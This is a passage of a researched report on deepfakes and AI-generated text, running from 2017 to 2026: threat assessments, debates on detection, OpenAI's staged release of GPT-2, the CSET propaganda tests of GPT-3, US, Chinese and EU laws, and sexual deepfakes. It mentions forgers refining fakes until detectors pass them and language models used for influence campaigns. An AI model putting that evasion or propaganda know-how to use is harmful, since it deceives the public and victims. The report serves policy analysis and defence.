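| Companies | Payment fraud; moving a share price with a faked event; moving it with bots; starting a run on a bank |
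| Markets | A sudden crash |
| Central banks and regulators | A faked official decision; floods of fake comments on proposed rules |

Bateman classes four of these scenarios, payment fraud and the three against individuals, as narrowcast, meaning that the criminal sends the forgery privately to one person or a few, often by telephone. The other six are broadcast, and reach the public through social media or the news. Broadcast forgeries are easier to counter because platforms can check a public video and journalists can expose it, but nobody is monitoring an ordinary phone call to an accounts clerk. Most policy discussion had been about broadcast forgeries, and Bateman urged the financial industry to draw attention to the private kind.

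He judged that criminals could already use synthetic media for payment fraud. They could swap faces during a live video call, and the poor picture quality of such calls would hide mistakes. The Arup fraud, three and a half years later, closely fits that description. He was less convinced by some of the more unusual scenarios. In one, a gang would clone the voices of all 50 US state governors and call people in the voice of the governor for their area code. Many people would find it odd for a governor to call asking for money. Fraudsters usually impersonate minor officials, whose calls are plausible and whose names are hard to check.

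Bateman found no serious threat to the stability of global finance or of healthy national markets, because forged media would have to be far more powerful than ordinary disinformation to destabilize them. He made an exception for emerging economies and countries already in a financial crisis, where a forged recording of an anxious banker would confirm what people feared. For companies, he worried about fabricated private remarks, because a chief executive cannot easily prove that a conversation never took place and has to rely on a good reputation, which some executives lack.

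Bateman advised starting with modest measures and watching how the problem developed. Banks could reconsider checks that rely on a customer's voice or face, and could add synthetic media to the attack information they already share. He thought heavy spending would be hard to justify while old computer systems were causing measurable losses. That was reasonable in 2020, but the advice works only if somebody collects data showing when modest measures are no longer enough, and Bateman expected that data to come too late.

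UCL's top ranking can be reconciled with Bateman's description of the present threat as low. The UCL delegates were considering the next 15 years, while Bateman was assessing the tools of 2020. They also addressed different questions. The delegates' "achievability" rating measured whether a criminal could commit a crime, and none of their four dimensions covered whether the criminal would prefer that method to an email. A bank security manager needed both assessments, because the ranking identified the threat to watch and Bateman's comparison showed which customers and payments it would reach first.

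### Whether detectors could keep up

Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, made the fullest case against alarm about political deepfakes. He wrote one paper for NATO StratCom COE in May 2020 and another, *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in July. He read the technical literature to work out what a propagandist would need: suitable recordings, skilled staff, time to train a model, and processors costing several thousand dollars each.

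Hwang expected simple tools to become easy for anyone to use, but thought that this would also make their output easier to detect. Researchers can train a detector on the thousands of examples that a popular face-swapping app leaves online, but they have no examples from a custom model kept secret until the week of an election. Hwang concluded that detection could largely contain crude deepfakes, and that the greater danger over time lay in a few tailored ones from well-resourced campaigns. He thought that practical obstacles, such as the need to avoid being traced, would hold back even those campaigns.

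Two of his four recommendations in July follow directly from this reasoning. He wanted a free "deepfake zoo" of synthetic media for training detectors, and grants to turn detection research into simple apps for journalists and others. He also proposed common standards for reporting progress in generative models, and the use of "radioactive" data, which are public training images that carry a hidden mark. A model trained on them produces fakes that a detector can recognise, so anyone who wanted to avoid detection would have to gather their own images.

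Hwang's argument depends on three conditions. First, somebody has to run a detector on the forgery, which doesn't happen with the phone calls Bateman describes. Second, exposing the forgery has to prevent the harm, which it does not do for a sexual image that everybody knows is false. Third, only a few sophisticated groups can have tools that are new to the detectors. Hwang knew that detectors often fail on methods they were not trained on, but in 2022 public image generators gave millions of people a new method, diffusion, at the same time, and some of the old forensic clues disappeared. His argument holds best for his main subject, organised political disinformation with face-swapped video.

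Caldwell and colleagues were more pessimistic. They thought algorithms might not be able to detect impersonation in the longer term, and that forgeries could spread by too many uncontrolled routes. In their view, a change in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence, but it would itself be harmful if people stopped trusting recordings altogether. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation left the matter open. It cited a tool trained on half a million manipulated images that far outperformed human examiners, but also Hany Farid's worry that forgers would adjust their software each time a detection method became public.

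The proposals also disagree over Farid's point. Hwang wanted detectors distributed as widely as possible. The European Parliament's study included limiting their distribution as a policy option, because a forger who has a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes. But newsrooms need detectors to check for fakes, and the study also warned against restricting access too narrowly. One compromise is to release most tools and withhold the newest for a while, but someone would then have to decide which newsrooms to trust with them.

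Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, was sceptical for a reason unrelated to technology. He called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, summarises his reasoning as being that people had heard so much about deepfakes that none would fool them. Like the liar's dividend, this argument depends on public suspicion, but it assumes that the suspicion falls on fakes and spares genuine recordings. Bateman cites contrary evidence from experiments in which a substantial minority still believed a deepfake after being explicitly warned that it was fake. A separate paper from NATO StratCom COE, on deepfakes in hostile influence campaigns, raised the opposite worry, that too many warnings could erode trust in genuine sources.

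Few deepfakes appeared in the 2020 American election, as sceptics had expected. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, found perhaps one notable incident, in which a campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter used an invented person with a computer-generated face. But the election tested only the warnings about politics, and could not show whether criminals would use cloned voices or whether private individuals would use the tools on people they knew.

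### The turn to text

Hwang was sceptical about video, but he warned in his paper for NATO StratCom COE that deepfakes might distract governments from less vivid uses of machine learning, such as swarms of false identities that hold believable conversations with real people. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol were more worried about deepfakes than he was, but they agreed about text. They thought that GPT-3 might prove to be "the next deepfake" in its impact. It could write phishing emails in languages that criminals had neglected, or imitate a chief executive's style from a few samples. It could also answer the first replies to a scam, so that the scammers spent their time only on the most promising victims.

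Bateman reports that in 2019 a Harvard student spent less than 100 dollars on an experiment with machine-generated public comments. The student, a self-described novice coder, trained a text generator on comments that people had sent to US regulators, then used it to write and submit 1,001 comments on a real proposal. These made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the agency received, and reviewers could not tell them from the human ones. The student later withdrew them. A US Senate report found that none of the 14 agencies it surveyed used technology to check that commenters were real people.

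CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and colleagues, 2021) then tested GPT-3 directly on six tasks a propagandist might want done, including writing many short messages on one theme, rewriting a news story from a different point of view, and composing appeals to particular religious or ethnic groups. GPT-3 did best at the short messages, and on harder tasks a human had to select and correct its output. To test persuasion, the researchers showed people five short messages that they had selected from GPT-3's output, and the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled. That is a large effect, but many people have no settled opinion on the subject, and the survey does not show that the change lasted or that a human writer would have done worse.

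Chessen predicted in 2017 that machines would write propaganda at almost no cost, but he had no system to test. The CSET team tested a real model, so they could say which parts of the job it did well and where people would still be necessary. But their method dated quickly because it measured only one model.

CSET worked with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on a broader assessment, and in October 2021 they held a workshop for 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy. Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which examined how language models would change who runs influence campaigns, how the campaigns behave and what they say. They expected lower costs to bring in new groups, including firms that sell propaganda as a service. Messages could become more persuasive,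 especially when the propagandist does not know the target's language well. They would also be harder to spot, because investigators could not search for copied text if a campaign never repeated its wording.

The report lists possible defences at four stages: when a company builds a model, when it gives people access, when the text spreads online, and when somebody reads it. The researchers did not think any one of these would be enough. OpenAI's involvement is a reason for some caution, since it was selling access to GPT-3 at the time. But the company also knew better than outsiders what its models could do, and it could act on several of the proposals itself.

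The workshop took place 13 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the report came out about six weeks after the release. By then, a company or ministry reading the report's advice on controlling access was already dealing with a product that anyone could use.

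## 2019 to 2022: what governments and companies did with the warnings

Legislators and technology companies began acting on deepfakes in 2019, before most of the rankings and sector assessments appeared. Some commissioned studies or offered research prizes. Others required labels on synthetic media or banned certain forgeries, and one company delayed the release of a text generator.

| Action | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
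|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal 2020: report on foreign deepfakes | Study | No public copy known; Congress repealed the yearly updates in 2022 |
| Same act: prize of up to 5 million dollars | Research prize | No sign that anyone held it |
| US act on GAN research, 2020 | Research support and a study | In force, though the government cancelled some deepfake grants in 2025 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019–20 | Research prize | Finished |
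| Platform policies, 2020 | Prohibition, with some labels | Meta moved from removal to labels in 2024 |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Delayed publication | Ended after nine months |
| Texas election law, 2019 | Prohibition | Untested, but a court struck down a neighbouring clause |
| California election law, 2019 | Prohibition on unlabelled fakes | A judge struck down two broader laws from 2024 |
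| Provenance standards, 2019–21 | Voluntary disclosure | Some cameras and image generators use them; platforms often don't show the result |
| Chinese rules, 2019 and 2023 | Disclosure rule and prohibition | In force and since extended |
| EU proposal, 2021 | Disclosure rule | Applies since August 2026 |

No known published study shows that any of these measures reduced fraud, abuse or political deception. The indirect evidence varies by measure, as does each measure's link to the earlier warnings.

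### The hearing of June 2019

On 13 June 2019 the US House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on deepfakes. According to the committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), its chairman, the California Democrat Adam Schiff, had feared during the 2016 election that Russian hackers would slip forged documents in among the genuine ones they had stolen. He also said that a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi had recently drawn millions of views within 48 hours. Schiff wanted social media companies to adopt policies at once, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

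Three of the four witnesses at the House Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing on deepfakes had written or acted on the early warnings. They were Danielle Citron, Jack Clark of OpenAI, who had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use, and David Doermann, who had started DARPA's MediFor programme. The fourth was Clint Watts, who researches Russian influence campaigns. Schiff used Chesney and Citron's term "liar's dividend" in his opening statement, so their work had clearly reached him. But neither of the two events he described involved a deepfake. The warnings probably gave the committee words for a fear it already had from 2016.

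Citron began with harm to individuals. She said that after a forged sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated, people posted Ayyub's home address alongside rape threats, and Ayyub could not work and stayed off online platforms for several months. Schiff asked about the Pelosi video, the legal immunity of platforms, and what the United States should do if Russia released a deepfake of Joe Biden. Russia was a natural subject for an intelligence committee, but this focus meant that no one in Congress that day was clearly responsible for addressing the best-documented harm in the testimony.

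The immunity comes from Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally frees websites from liability for what their users post. Citron repeated the proposal from her paper with Chesney to make this immunity conditional on reasonable moderation. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, replied that everything would depend on who defined "reasonable", and that whoever builds a filter puts their own bias into it. Citron answered that courts define reasonable conduct in negligence cases all the time. Congress has not adopted her proposal.

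Citron and Watts also disagreed about the Pelosi video. Citron thought Facebook should have taken it down. Watts feared that a rule against all altered content would catch satire, such as *The Onion*'s doctored pictures of Biden waxing his car outside the White House, and preferred that companies send the fastest-spreading posts to human reviewers first.

Watts (2019), a written statement in *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, makes six recommendations. The first would ban American officials and agencies from making false content, the opposite of what Stein and Chessen had proposed. Others would have cameras or software sign files with their date, time and place of origin, and would have platforms agree on labels for synthetic media. Companies and regulators have since acted most on these last two ideas.

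After the hearing, Schiff told reporters that federal regulation was "worthy of serious consideration" but could only suppress the problem, according to an Associated Press story in the Southeast Missourian. Congress first asked for more information.

### Reports that few people saw

On 20 December 2019, President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, the first federal law with provisions on deepfakes. According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, the act gave the Director of National Intelligence six months to report on how foreign governments, especially China and Russia, could use deepfakes and machine-written text. The report also had to cover possible countermeasures and how quickly and accurately the intelligence agencies could identify a fake.

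The Director must also notify the intelligence committees of credible information that a foreign entity is targeting American elections with deepfakes. Under the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, this duty arises only if the agencies can also attribute the campaign to a foreign government, an affiliate or an individual. Schiff had told the hearing that attribution would be a constant challenge. A well-hidden campaign, presumably the kind Congress would most want to hear about, may therefore never trigger a notice.

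The report was due by 17 June 2020, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. No public copy is known. Rob Miller asked the Director's office for it in a request posted on the public-records site MuckRock, with an answer due by January 2023. The office replied that about 575 cases were ahead of his, and the posted exchange ends without a document. The exchange doesn't show whether Congress received the report. But in May 2021, almost a year after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2021) listed as an open question whether the agencies had adequate information about foreign deepfake technology. The report was supposed to answer that question, and the briefing doesn't mention it.

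Congress had also asked for yearly updates. It repealed that requirement on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The same act let the Director award up to 5 million dollars in prizes for automatic detection, and Congress gave the contest to IARPA. C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019) reported that military leaders were imagining a doctored video of a national security leader giving orders that he or she never gave. Allen and Chan had described almost the same danger in their 2017 report for the director of IARPA. The similar scenario and the choice of IARPA suggest a possible link, though the idea was common by then.

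IARPA apparently never held the contest. Its *Prize Challenges*, as archived a year after the act, lists contests on lie detection, geopolitical forecasting and spotting activity in parking-lot video, but none on deepfakes. IARPA could have held one later, but there is no known record of it. The act allowed the prize but did not require it, so the agency broke no law by not holding the contest.

The next defence act required more studies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the act ordered the Defense Department to assess the threat that deepfakes posed to service members and their families. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), it also required the Department of Homeland Security to report on digital forgery every year for five years. This revived a bill that the Senate had passed in October 2019. That bill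 was unusually broad, covering fraud, civil rights violations and harm to individuals as well as foreign propaganda. Homeland Security published a report on digital forgeries in January 2023. Studies can reduce harm only through later decisions, and no decision is publicly traceable to any of these studies.

### Research into detection

The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act, became law on 23 December 2020. It has the clearest documented link to the June 2019 hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) lists in the bill's history. The committee also cited press coverage of lawmakers' warnings about the 2020 election. Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, had introduced the House version three months after the hearing.

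The act requires the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, to support work on detecting and watermarking synthetic media and on how people respond to such media. It also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on measurements and standards. The two agencies had a year to report to Congress on whether they could work with private companies on detection.

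In the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), the U.S. Congress found that GANs were unlikely to remain the only way to make credible deepfakes, and it extended the act's research to "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content". Diffusion models confirmed this less than two years later, and the act needed no amendment to cover them. Few other warnings from these years allowed so explicitly for a change of method.

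The act changed less than its text suggests. The Congressional Budget Office expected no significant cost at NSF because the agency was already doing the work through existing grants. It estimated that NIST would need ten more employees and that the whole bill would cost about $6 million up to 2025. NIST (2021) described an annual media forensics contest open to researchers worldwide, but the agency had run similar tests for DARPA before the act, so the contest may also have happened without it.

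In April 2025 NSF terminated about 430 grants worth some $328 million. Their many subjects included science education for underserved students, deepfake detection, disinformation and election security, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). NSF's director said the agency would no longer fund research meant to combat misinformation if that research could be used to infringe on Americans' right to free speech. Under the IOGAN Act, NSF still "shall support" research on synthetic content, but the act sets no funding amount, so the agency can probably meet the duty with very few grants.

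### Facebook's detection contest

Facebook acted faster than Congress. In September 2019, three months after the hearing, it announced a competition to build deepfake detectors and set aside $10 million for the contest, research grants and prizes. Fortune (2019) reported this alongside Schiff's call for social media companies to act, but noted little evidence so far of deepfakes in political disinformation. When the results came out, Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said deepfakes were "not currently a big issue" on the company's platforms, but that he had learned to prepare in advance (Fortune, 2020). He also complained that researchers spent a lot of effort on making fakes and almost none on detecting them.

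This is one of the period's clearest cases of acting on a warning, since Schroepfer admitted that he was paying for protection against something that had not yet happened. But the lesson he said he had learned "the hard way" came from the company's previous few years, which included the 2016 Russian campaign.

For a deepfake detection challenge, Facebook hired more than 3,000 actors and made 115,000 ten-second videos, some altered by various methods. According to Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after deepfake detection challenge*, 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. Competitors could test their models on a public set of videos. Facebook then ran the models on a set that nobody outside the company had seen.

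Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* reported that the best model scored above 80 per cent on the public set and about 65 per cent on the unseen one, where no entrant reached 70 per cent. Nobody fully explained the drop, but one guess was that the videos Facebook had made differed subtly from deepfakes made elsewhere.

On a platform where deepfakes are rare, a detector that is right 65 per cent of the time would mostly flag genuine videos. If one video in 1,000 were a deepfake and the detector were equally accurate on fakes and real videos, then out of a million uploads it would catch 650 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag 349,650 genuine videos. Only about one alarm in 540 would be correct. A company could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a video, but it would then miss more fakes.

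The results support Tim Hwang's caveat, from the same summer, that detectors often fail on unfamiliar methods. Entrants in Facebook's contest had over 100,000 examples and still did badly on new material. The contest did give researchers a large public collection of videos and several open-source detectors, a reasonable outcome for a research prize.

### The platform rules of 2020

After the hearing, Schiff wrote to Facebook, Google and Twitter in July 2019 to ask what they planned to do about synthetic media. Facebook announced its policy on 6 January 2020, and Twitter announced one a month later. The timing is consistent with Schiff having influenced them, but both companies also faced an election and embarrassment over the Pelosi video, so his letters may only have sped up their decisions.

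Facebook promised to remove a video if it was both made with AI and edited in ways that would probably mislead an average person into thinking that its subject had said words that he or she did not say. The company exempted satire and videos in which an editor had only cut words or changed their order. The two conditions closely matched the danger that Schiff and the law professors had described, but they did not cover the Pelosi video that Facebook had just dealt with, which an editor had merely slowed down.

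Twitter's rule applied to any deceptive alteration, whatever the tool, and the company could label a post as well as remove it. Twitter first used the label in March 2020, on a conventionally edited clip of Joe Biden.

Very few political deepfakes appeared in 2020, so that year's election couldn't show whether either rule worked. Facebook's rule was tested in 2023, when a user posted real footage of Biden, looped to make him seem to touch his granddaughter improperly. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, left it up. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, upheld the choice under the rule but called the rule incoherent because it focused on how a video was made rather than the harm it might do. Meta responded by labelling far more AI content and, from July 2024, no longer removing videos solely for breaking the manipulated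 media rule. It still removes posts that break its other rules, such as those on election interference.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

Among companies, OpenAI made the decision most directly linked to the warnings. In February 2019 it published only a small version of GPT-2, explaining that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. Brundage and colleagues had described all of these uses a year earlier. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2018 report.

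OpenAI also largely followed the report's suggestion of assessing sensitive results before publishing them. It released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and gave several outside groups early access to study misuse. Together with the shared authors and argument, this is close to conclusive evidence that the report influenced OpenAI. However, these authors presumably held the same views before they wrote the report, so the company might have hesitated over GPT-2 even without the Oxford workshop.

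The delay did not keep a model of this size from the public for long. In August two recent Brown University graduates published one, trained with about 50,000 dollars' worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It seems more likely that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth using for propaganda than that the caution had worked, because no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release either.

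In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers only through its own servers. Its stated reasons included that this made it easier to respond to misuse and that selling access would pay for research. This was the central access licensing that the 2018 report had suggested investigating. Since 2024 OpenAI has published accounts of propagandists and fraudsters whose access it has cut off, so the method does let a company stop a customer it has identified, though the customer can still move to a model that anyone can download.

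### Election laws and the courts

Texas passed the first American law against election deepfakes, which took effect on 1 September 2019. Under the law, it is a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a fine of 4,000 dollars. An analysis that the state Senate published with the bill questioned whether a complete ban on deepfakes would be constitutional, and said the technology's greatest potential threat might be to elections. This approach is consistent with Chesney and Citron's reasoning, including their point that a forgery does the most damage during a short period.

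Texas legislators were thinking of video, and their law's definition covers only video. It does not cover a forged sound recording like the one in Slovakia in 2023. No conviction under the law is known.

California followed in October 2019. Its law let candidates sue anyone who distributed a deceptively altered recording of them close to an election with "actual malice", meaning that the distributor knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Distributors who clearly labeled the recording as altered were protected. Marc Berman, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, argued that voters have a right to know when someone has manipulated the images and audio they are shown. Legislators later extended the law's expiry date to the start of 2027.

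When Californian legislators returned to the subject in 2024, they went much further. One new law applied to unlabelled deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote, and another, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr. Reagan, sued. His video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris had spread widely that July, and Governor Gavin Newsom had responded by promising to make such videos illegal. Legislators had introduced both bills in February, so the video can't have prompted them, but it may have helped to get them signed.

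A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended the 120-day law, AB 2839, within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). In August 2025 he ruled against both that law and the takedown law. He found that the takedown law conflicted with Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled against AB 2839 on free speech grounds in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025). The label it required on parody was meant to protect satirists but forced them to spoil their own jokes. A state that restricts political speech because of its content generally has to show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason but found that California could have used gentler means, according to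 Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides were still filing arguments in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls has also sued over a similar law in Minnesota.

In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which made election deepfakes punishable by jail from February to November of every election year. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the state had failed to show that educating voters would work less well than the law. Chesney and Citron had warned in 2018 that such education would also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. The legal test did not require the judge to solve that problem, but the ruling leaves Hawaii relying on voter education, which makes the problem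 worse.

No court has yet ruled on the Texas deepfake clause, but two have ruled on a neighbouring clause of the same section, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. In 2023 a state appeals court found that clause so broad that it covered anonymous speech and satire, according to the National Law Review. The state's highest criminal court agreed the next year in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford* (McClure, 2024). Anyone charged under the deepfake clause would certainly cite that decision, although the deepfake clause is narrower because it requires an intent to deceive.

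Chesney and Citron had predicted that broad bans would fail in court, and that forecast has held up better than their expectation of a decisive deepfake. There is no good evidence that state deepfake laws prevented anything. In 2020 only Texas and California had them, but deepfakes were just as rare in campaigns in the other 48 states.

A general federal rule is still only a proposal. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act* (2026), a bill from June, would make AI labels enforceable by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The Commission could exempt trivial content and name technical standards that companies could follow to avoid penalties.

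### Proving where a file came from

In November 2019 Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative. In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies set up a body called C2PA to write a common technical standard for tracing the origin of media files, and it published the first version in January 2022. The founders cited deepfakes and disinformation as reasons. They also argued that if forgers can stay ahead of detection, it may be easier to prove that genuine files are genuine.

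A camera or editing program that uses the standard attaches to each file a record of the device or software that made it and any later edits. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes even one pixel without adding to the record, the hash no longer matches.

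Provenance is information about a file's history, so it can't rule out that a scene was staged. A missing record proves nothing, because most cameras still don't create one. Screenshots drop the record, and many platforms strip it when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

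Leica, Nikon and Sony have built the C2PA provenance standard into some cameras, and OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the images it generates. It is the most widely adopted of the measures from these years. It mainly helps newsrooms check photographs, and does not protect an accounts clerk from a faked video call.

### China's labels

China was the first large country to make labels on deepfakes compulsory. In November 2019 its internet regulator and two ministry-level bodies issued rules on online audio and video, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Anyone who used deep learning to make or publish fake audio or video had to label it conspicuously, and nobody could use the technology to make or spread false news. The regulators cited the risks of deepfakes to national security, social order and individuals' rights, but the rules mention no foresight exercise. A more direct prompt may have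 been Zao, a face-swapping app that became hugely popular in August 2019 and drew a government reprimand over its handling of users' data.

The deep synthesis rules, in force from 10 January 2023, are much more detailed. They require providers to:

- put a hidden mark in everything their systems generate or edit;
- add a visible label where the public might be confused, for example with a cloned voice or a swapped face;
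- verify users' real identities;
- tell users to get the consent of people whose faces or voices they edit.

China's rules on synthetic media ban removing the marks that identify AI-generated content. The government issued the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They already covered machine-written text and chatbots, so China had rules for generative AI before the public had heard much about it. Since September 2025, further measures have required platforms to look for the hidden marks and warn users about suspected AI content.

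China's rules require labels on synthetic media and ban some uses of it. The ban on false news gives the authorities a power over political speech that no American court would allow. Regulators publish figures for the posts, accounts and products they have removed, but these are a poor measure of the harm that remains. In April 2023, three months after the rules took effect, a fraudster used an unlabelled face swap on a video call to pose as a friend of a Chinese businessman, who transferred 4.3 million yuan, about 600,000 dollars.

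### The European disclosure duty

The European Commission proposed a similar duty in its draft AI Act of April 2021. Anyone using an AI system to make a deepfake would have to disclose that the content was artificial, with exceptions for policing, free expression and the arts. The Commission explained that such systems carry specific risks of manipulation, and that disclosure lets people make informed choices. The European Parliament's study of deepfakes appeared three months later, too late to have prompted the proposal, but it may have informed the negotiations that followed.

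Legislators kept the duty to disclose deepfakes. Article 50 of the final act, which became law in 2024, also requires companies that supply generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. The act's definition of a deepfake covers objects, places and events as well as people. The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An amendment that summer gave suppliers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks.

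Article 50 doesn't bind people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate therefore has no duty to label it, and a label would not help the classmate. The duty will mostly apply to advertisers, broadcasters, political parties and film-makers, who rarely set out to commit fraud. If enough honest users comply, unlabelled synthetic media could still come to look more suspicious over time, but four months is too short a time to tell.

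## 2017 to 2026: sexual deepfakes, who warned of them and when laws followed

The first widespread use of face-swapping software was to make pornography, and within about three months the victims included women who were not public figures.

### From Reddit to DeepNude

The Reddit forum for these videos opened on 2 November 2017, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace. On 11 December, in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, the journalist Samantha Cole (2017) described a video that seemed to show the actor Gal Gadot having sex, and wrote that it would soon be trivially easy to fabricate a believable video of anyone.

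The forum's members were interested in women they knew as well as in celebrities. Some posted fakes of their high school girlfriends and other private citizens without their knowledge, according to Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn*. By mid-January 2018 members had written FakeApp, which let people who could not program use the face-swapping method, as Vice reported later that year. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February.

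Two weeks later Chesney and Citron wrote in their Lawfare post that "cyber stalkers are sure to use fake sex videos to torment victims". They were right, but by then this was more a description of current events than a forecast. They were further ahead of events in expecting criminals to extort money with fakes that victims would struggle to disprove. The FBI warned the public in June 2023 that such schemes were under way.

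Citron also explained the harm, which the 2017 reports had not. She told Deeptrace that the videos take away a woman's sense that her body is her own, and can make it hard for her to stay online, keep a job or feel safe. Later research supports her. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites a finding by Clare McGlynn and colleagues that intimate image abuse often causes a "social rupture" in victims' lives. A threat to publish can be enough to harm the victim, even if no one else sees the images.

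Making such images soon took no skill. DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. The free version added a large watermark, which users could remove by paying 50 dollars. The developers had trained the software only on images of women, so it could not do the same to men. Cole reported on the app on 27 June, and within a day heavy demand took the site down. The developers withdrew the app, saying the world was not ready, then sold it in July for 30,000 dollars. Copies kept circulating, and two new websites offered supposedly improved versions from a dollar a picture.

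Cole's exposure of DeepNude got its official site closed but also advertised the tool. According to the developers' sale listing, the site had 545,162 visits in June, and Ajder and colleagues think most of the activity came in the day after the story. Journalists can't easily avoid advertising a tool like this when they write about it, but they can leave out its name, as Ajder and colleagues did for the pornographic sites they studied.

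### How Deeptrace arrived at 96 per cent

Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, almost twice the 7,964 it had found the previous December. It classified 96 per cent as pornographic. Nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of the pornographic videos, and ordinary pornography sites held another 802. Four of the nine sites had together drawn more than 134 million views.

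The researchers searched for pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes in different ways. They found specialist pornography sites through Google and links on deepfake forums, and searched the ten most popular general pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube that search mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes. They would have missed any deepfakes on ordinary YouTube channels, which inflates the pornographic share. If they missed 2,000 such videos, the true share was 84 per cent. They would have had to miss more than 13,000 for pornography to fall below half, so the main finding is fairly safe.

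Other omissions probably had the opposite effect. All of the sources were in English. The count excluded videos shared privately and all still images, including everything DeepNude produced. The researchers may have counted some fakes made without AI on two of the pornographic sites, because they couldn't tell the difference.

The 96 per cent figure is a share of published videos, most of which had been labelled as deepfakes, not a share of victims or of harm. Ajder and colleagues reported that all the people in the pornographic videos they analysed were women and that 99 per cent worked in entertainment. But they identified people by looking up names from the videos in Wikidata, a public database of notable people. Private women normally have no entry there, so the method was unlikely to find them.

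Henry Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was all about politics and fraud, and that many people were forgetting the harm deepfake pornography was already doing. His own report for Deeptrace had three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity. Deeptrace sold detection and monitoring services, which are more useful to a bank or a government than to a woman in a video that everyone knows is fake.

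### Measuring the harm since 2022

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. The available figures can't be added together because they count different things, such as videos, viewers, victims, website visitors or criminal images.

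Counts of deepfake videos vary widely by source. Ofcom cites a 2023 finding by Home Security Heroes, an online security company, that the number of deepfake videos had risen by 550 per cent since 2019 and that 98 per cent were sexual. If the company started from Deeptrace's total, there were about 95,000 deepfake videos in 2023. My Image My Choice, a campaign group, found 276,149 sexual deepfake videos on the leading sites that year, almost three times as many. Both totals are far above the 2019 one, but they mostly cover published videos of famous people. In 2024, Channel 4 News found almost 4,000 celebrities and other well-known people on the five most visited sites.

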